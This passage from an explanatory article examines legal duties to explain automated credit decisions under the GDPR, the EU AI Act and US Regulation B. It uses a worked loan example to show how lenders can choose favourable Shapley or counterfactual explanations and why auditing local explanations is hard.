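The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must describe the calculation behind the decision and not a different one, however clearly explained. The Court said that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the equal-weighting score Dun & Bradstreet had sent to CK, the company must explain how it reached that assessment. The Court suggested that in a case like hers it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the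 result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The Court left the decision to the Austrian judges, however, and did not endorse a particular algorithm.

CK also wanted to check what the agency told her. An expert in the Austrian case recommended giving her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data are treated as the same. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Such a list contains other people's data, and the agency regarded its method as a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company with such objections must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access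 when it would compromise a trade secret.

The right covers only decisions without real human involvement, but a lender can't avoid it just by buying credit scores from another company. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

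### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to supply clear instructions and to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, called deployers, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This duty helps a bank that buys a scoring model, but gives nothing directly to the bank's customers. Bordt and colleagues interpreted nearly the same wording in an earlier draft as requiring transparency about how the system works, but not necessarily explanations of individual outputs.

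Article 86 does give the person affected a right to have the deployer explain what role the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes an exception for safety components in critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A household that lost power because an operator acted on a load forecast would therefore have no claim under Article 86.

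These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the same dates for the transparency duty.

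It is less clear whether Article 86, which was also due to apply from 2 August 2026, has been postponed. The European Commission's *Article 86*, based on the amended Act, shows no change to the article's wording. The right to an explanation already applies if the postponement covers only the requirements for designing and operating high-risk systems, but if it covers everything that concerns Annex III systems, the right will not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, an applicant refused by a computer has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

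### Specific reasons for refusing credit

US law imposes a narrower duty that predates the current debate. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach the required score isn't enough. Lenders usually comply by giving up to four standard reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to credit limits. The provision has no exception for models the lender finds hard to interpret, but it doesn't require the lender to say how much each reason counted or what would have led to approval.

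### Which method fits which duty

Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 8 per cent. Its model starts at 4 per cent and adds 2 percentage points for anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. It adds 6 points for anyone who both has an income below €30,000 and lives in a particular district. An applicant who meets all three conditions has a predicted risk of 12 per cent.

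The Shapley values, relative to someone who meets none of them, are 2 points for the job and 3 points each for income and district. This gives the bank a ranked list of reasons, which suits Regulation B. But the applicant might conclude that staying in the job for a year would help. After that year, the predicted risk would be 10 per cent, and the bank would refuse again.

A counterfactual avoids that mistake. With an income of €30,000, the predicted risk would have been 6 per cent and the bank would have approved the loan. The Court suggested this kind of statement, but it doesn't mention the district, although living elsewhere would also have reduced the risk to 6 per cent. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.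 An applicant told only about income couldn't challenge the use of the district.

If the bank disclosed its three rules, the applicant could work out both counterfactuals and why more time in the job would not be enough. But the bank would have to summarise a readable model with a hundred curves to meet the GDPR's requirement for concise information.

None of the four legal texts prescribes a method, so the last column of the table is a judgement about fit.

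| Duty | Who receives the explanation | What it must convey | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Applicant | How the company actually used the applicant's data | Short readable model, or several counterfactuals |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Attribution or counterfactual for the elements only |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Bank | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Readable model, or global explanations with accuracy figures |
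| Regulation B | Applicant | The specific principal reasons for refusal | Attribution, or the rules of a readable model |

No method of explaining a model can fully satisfy Article 86, because the system's role in a decision also depends on how people use it. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, has to say whether an employee could have approved it despite the system's score.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

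Most explanation methods come from settings where everyone has the same goal, such as a team looking for faults in its own model. Bordt and colleagues call these settings cooperative, but they call a refused loan adversarial, because the applicant may want grounds to contest the decision and the bank wants a decision that nobody can contest. People can come to trust an adviser whose explanations repeatedly prove right, and an adviser who expects more questions has a reason to be honest. But someone who applies for one loan gets one explanation and usually cannot test it.

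The bank can get an explanation that suits it without lying. It can compare the refused applicant with any of three people, each of whom has been in their job longer and has a predicted risk of 4 per cent.

| Person used for comparison | Job (points) | Income (points) | District (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, different district | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Higher income, same district | 2 | 6 | 0 |
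| Low income, different district | 2 | 0 | 6 |

All three rows contain correct Shapley values and account for the same 8 points. A bank worried about a discrimination complaint would prefer the second row, in which the district has no effect. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two population groups. When they took the reference data from one group instead of both, almost all the credit moved from one input to the other.

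The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings, and which of many counterfactuals to give. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. A developer may find that variety useful, but in a dispute it lets the bank choose the least damaging one. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately produce misleading explanations.

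Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for adversarial contexts. They argue that a complicated black box has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider can't show that the bank picked the wrong one. Their demonstrations use a few small public datasets, but they ran the methods with recommended settings where these existed and did not tune them to disagree. The argument is strongest against attributions. A counterfactual describes what the model would have decided on an altered application, so anyone who can run the model once on that application can check it. The bank can still choose whichever true counterfactual suits it.

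### How many cases an auditor needs

Applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data that would take. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region of similar cases where the rule is supposed to match the model. They count an explanation as unacceptable if the rule and the model disagree on at least a chosen share γ of the cases in its region. The auditor sees a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, and has to estimate how many of the explanations are unacceptable.

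The difficulty depends mainly on λ, the share of cases that fall in the smallest region. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from its region, and if λ is one in a million, a million applicants will include only about one from the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample must grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. For any auditor with much less data, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time.

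Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the auditor has one extra case per region, and the explanations are wrong on 10 per cent of these cases. Every explanation could be failing on a tenth of its region, which would be acceptable with γ = 20 per cent. But with only one case per region, the auditor can't rule out that a fifth of the explanations fail on half of their regions, which would be unacceptable, and the rest are perfect.

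They also describe an auditing procedure that works with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

cases, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations. Suppose γ is 0.2, both errors are 0.1, and each explanation covers half the range of every input. If the inputs are independent and evenly spread, a region covers an eighth of all cases with three inputs, and the auditor needs about 20,000 cases. With 20 inputs, it covers about one case in a million, and the auditor needs about 2.6 billion.

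A provider could make the regions larger, but a simple rule would then often be wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the region it covers or applies to a share of the data that shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

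The result doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no clear region or local rule, and its lower bound applies to the worst case for each auditor. Auditing can be easier on small tables, where Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchor rules can be auditable. But even a successful audit shows only that the explanations match the model nearby, and they could still mislead in other ways.

### What could make explanations checkable

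A regulator could prescribe the method, the settings and the baseline to stop lenders choosing a convenient combination, and Bordt and colleagues accept that good defaults exist for some settings, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood. But the lender would still choose the model, which also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for patients on whom they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression of similar accuracy. A fixed method would therefore make explanations easier to compare, but lenders could still shape them to suit their own interests.

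An auditor with enough access to submit made-up applications doesn't have to wait for similar people to apply. With the same settings as above, about 2,500 applications from within a region would be enough to test its explanation, however rare such applicants are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third party with more access as the only way forward for complex models. In the EU, data-protection authorities can already demand all the information they need, and their staff are bound to secrecy, which answers part of the objection about trade secrets.

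Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with such access should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. In the loan example, the examiner can find the effect of the district with just four made-up applicants who have each been in their jobs for more than a year.

| Income | Risk in the particular district (%) | Risk elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below €30,000 | 10 | 4 |
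| €30,000 or more | 4 | 4 |

The bank can't hide this result through its choice of baseline. With real applications, the examiner could also compare approval rates between groups, or check whether people who would have repaid are equally likely to get a loan in every group. Full access to the code and training data allows further tests, but Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a large team's system takes staff and money that an examiner may not have.

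The lender could also use a readable model, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. The applicant or an auditor can then check the arithmetic against the model. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict. Lenders would still choose the inputs and could pick, from several equally accurate models, the one that looks best.

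Testing outcomes can't replace the explanation owed to an individual. A credit agency might have treated every group equally and still rated CK a poor risk because of a wrong entry in her file. The GDPR gives her a separate right to see her data and have errors corrected, but only an explanation would tell her whether the wrong entry had affected the decision.
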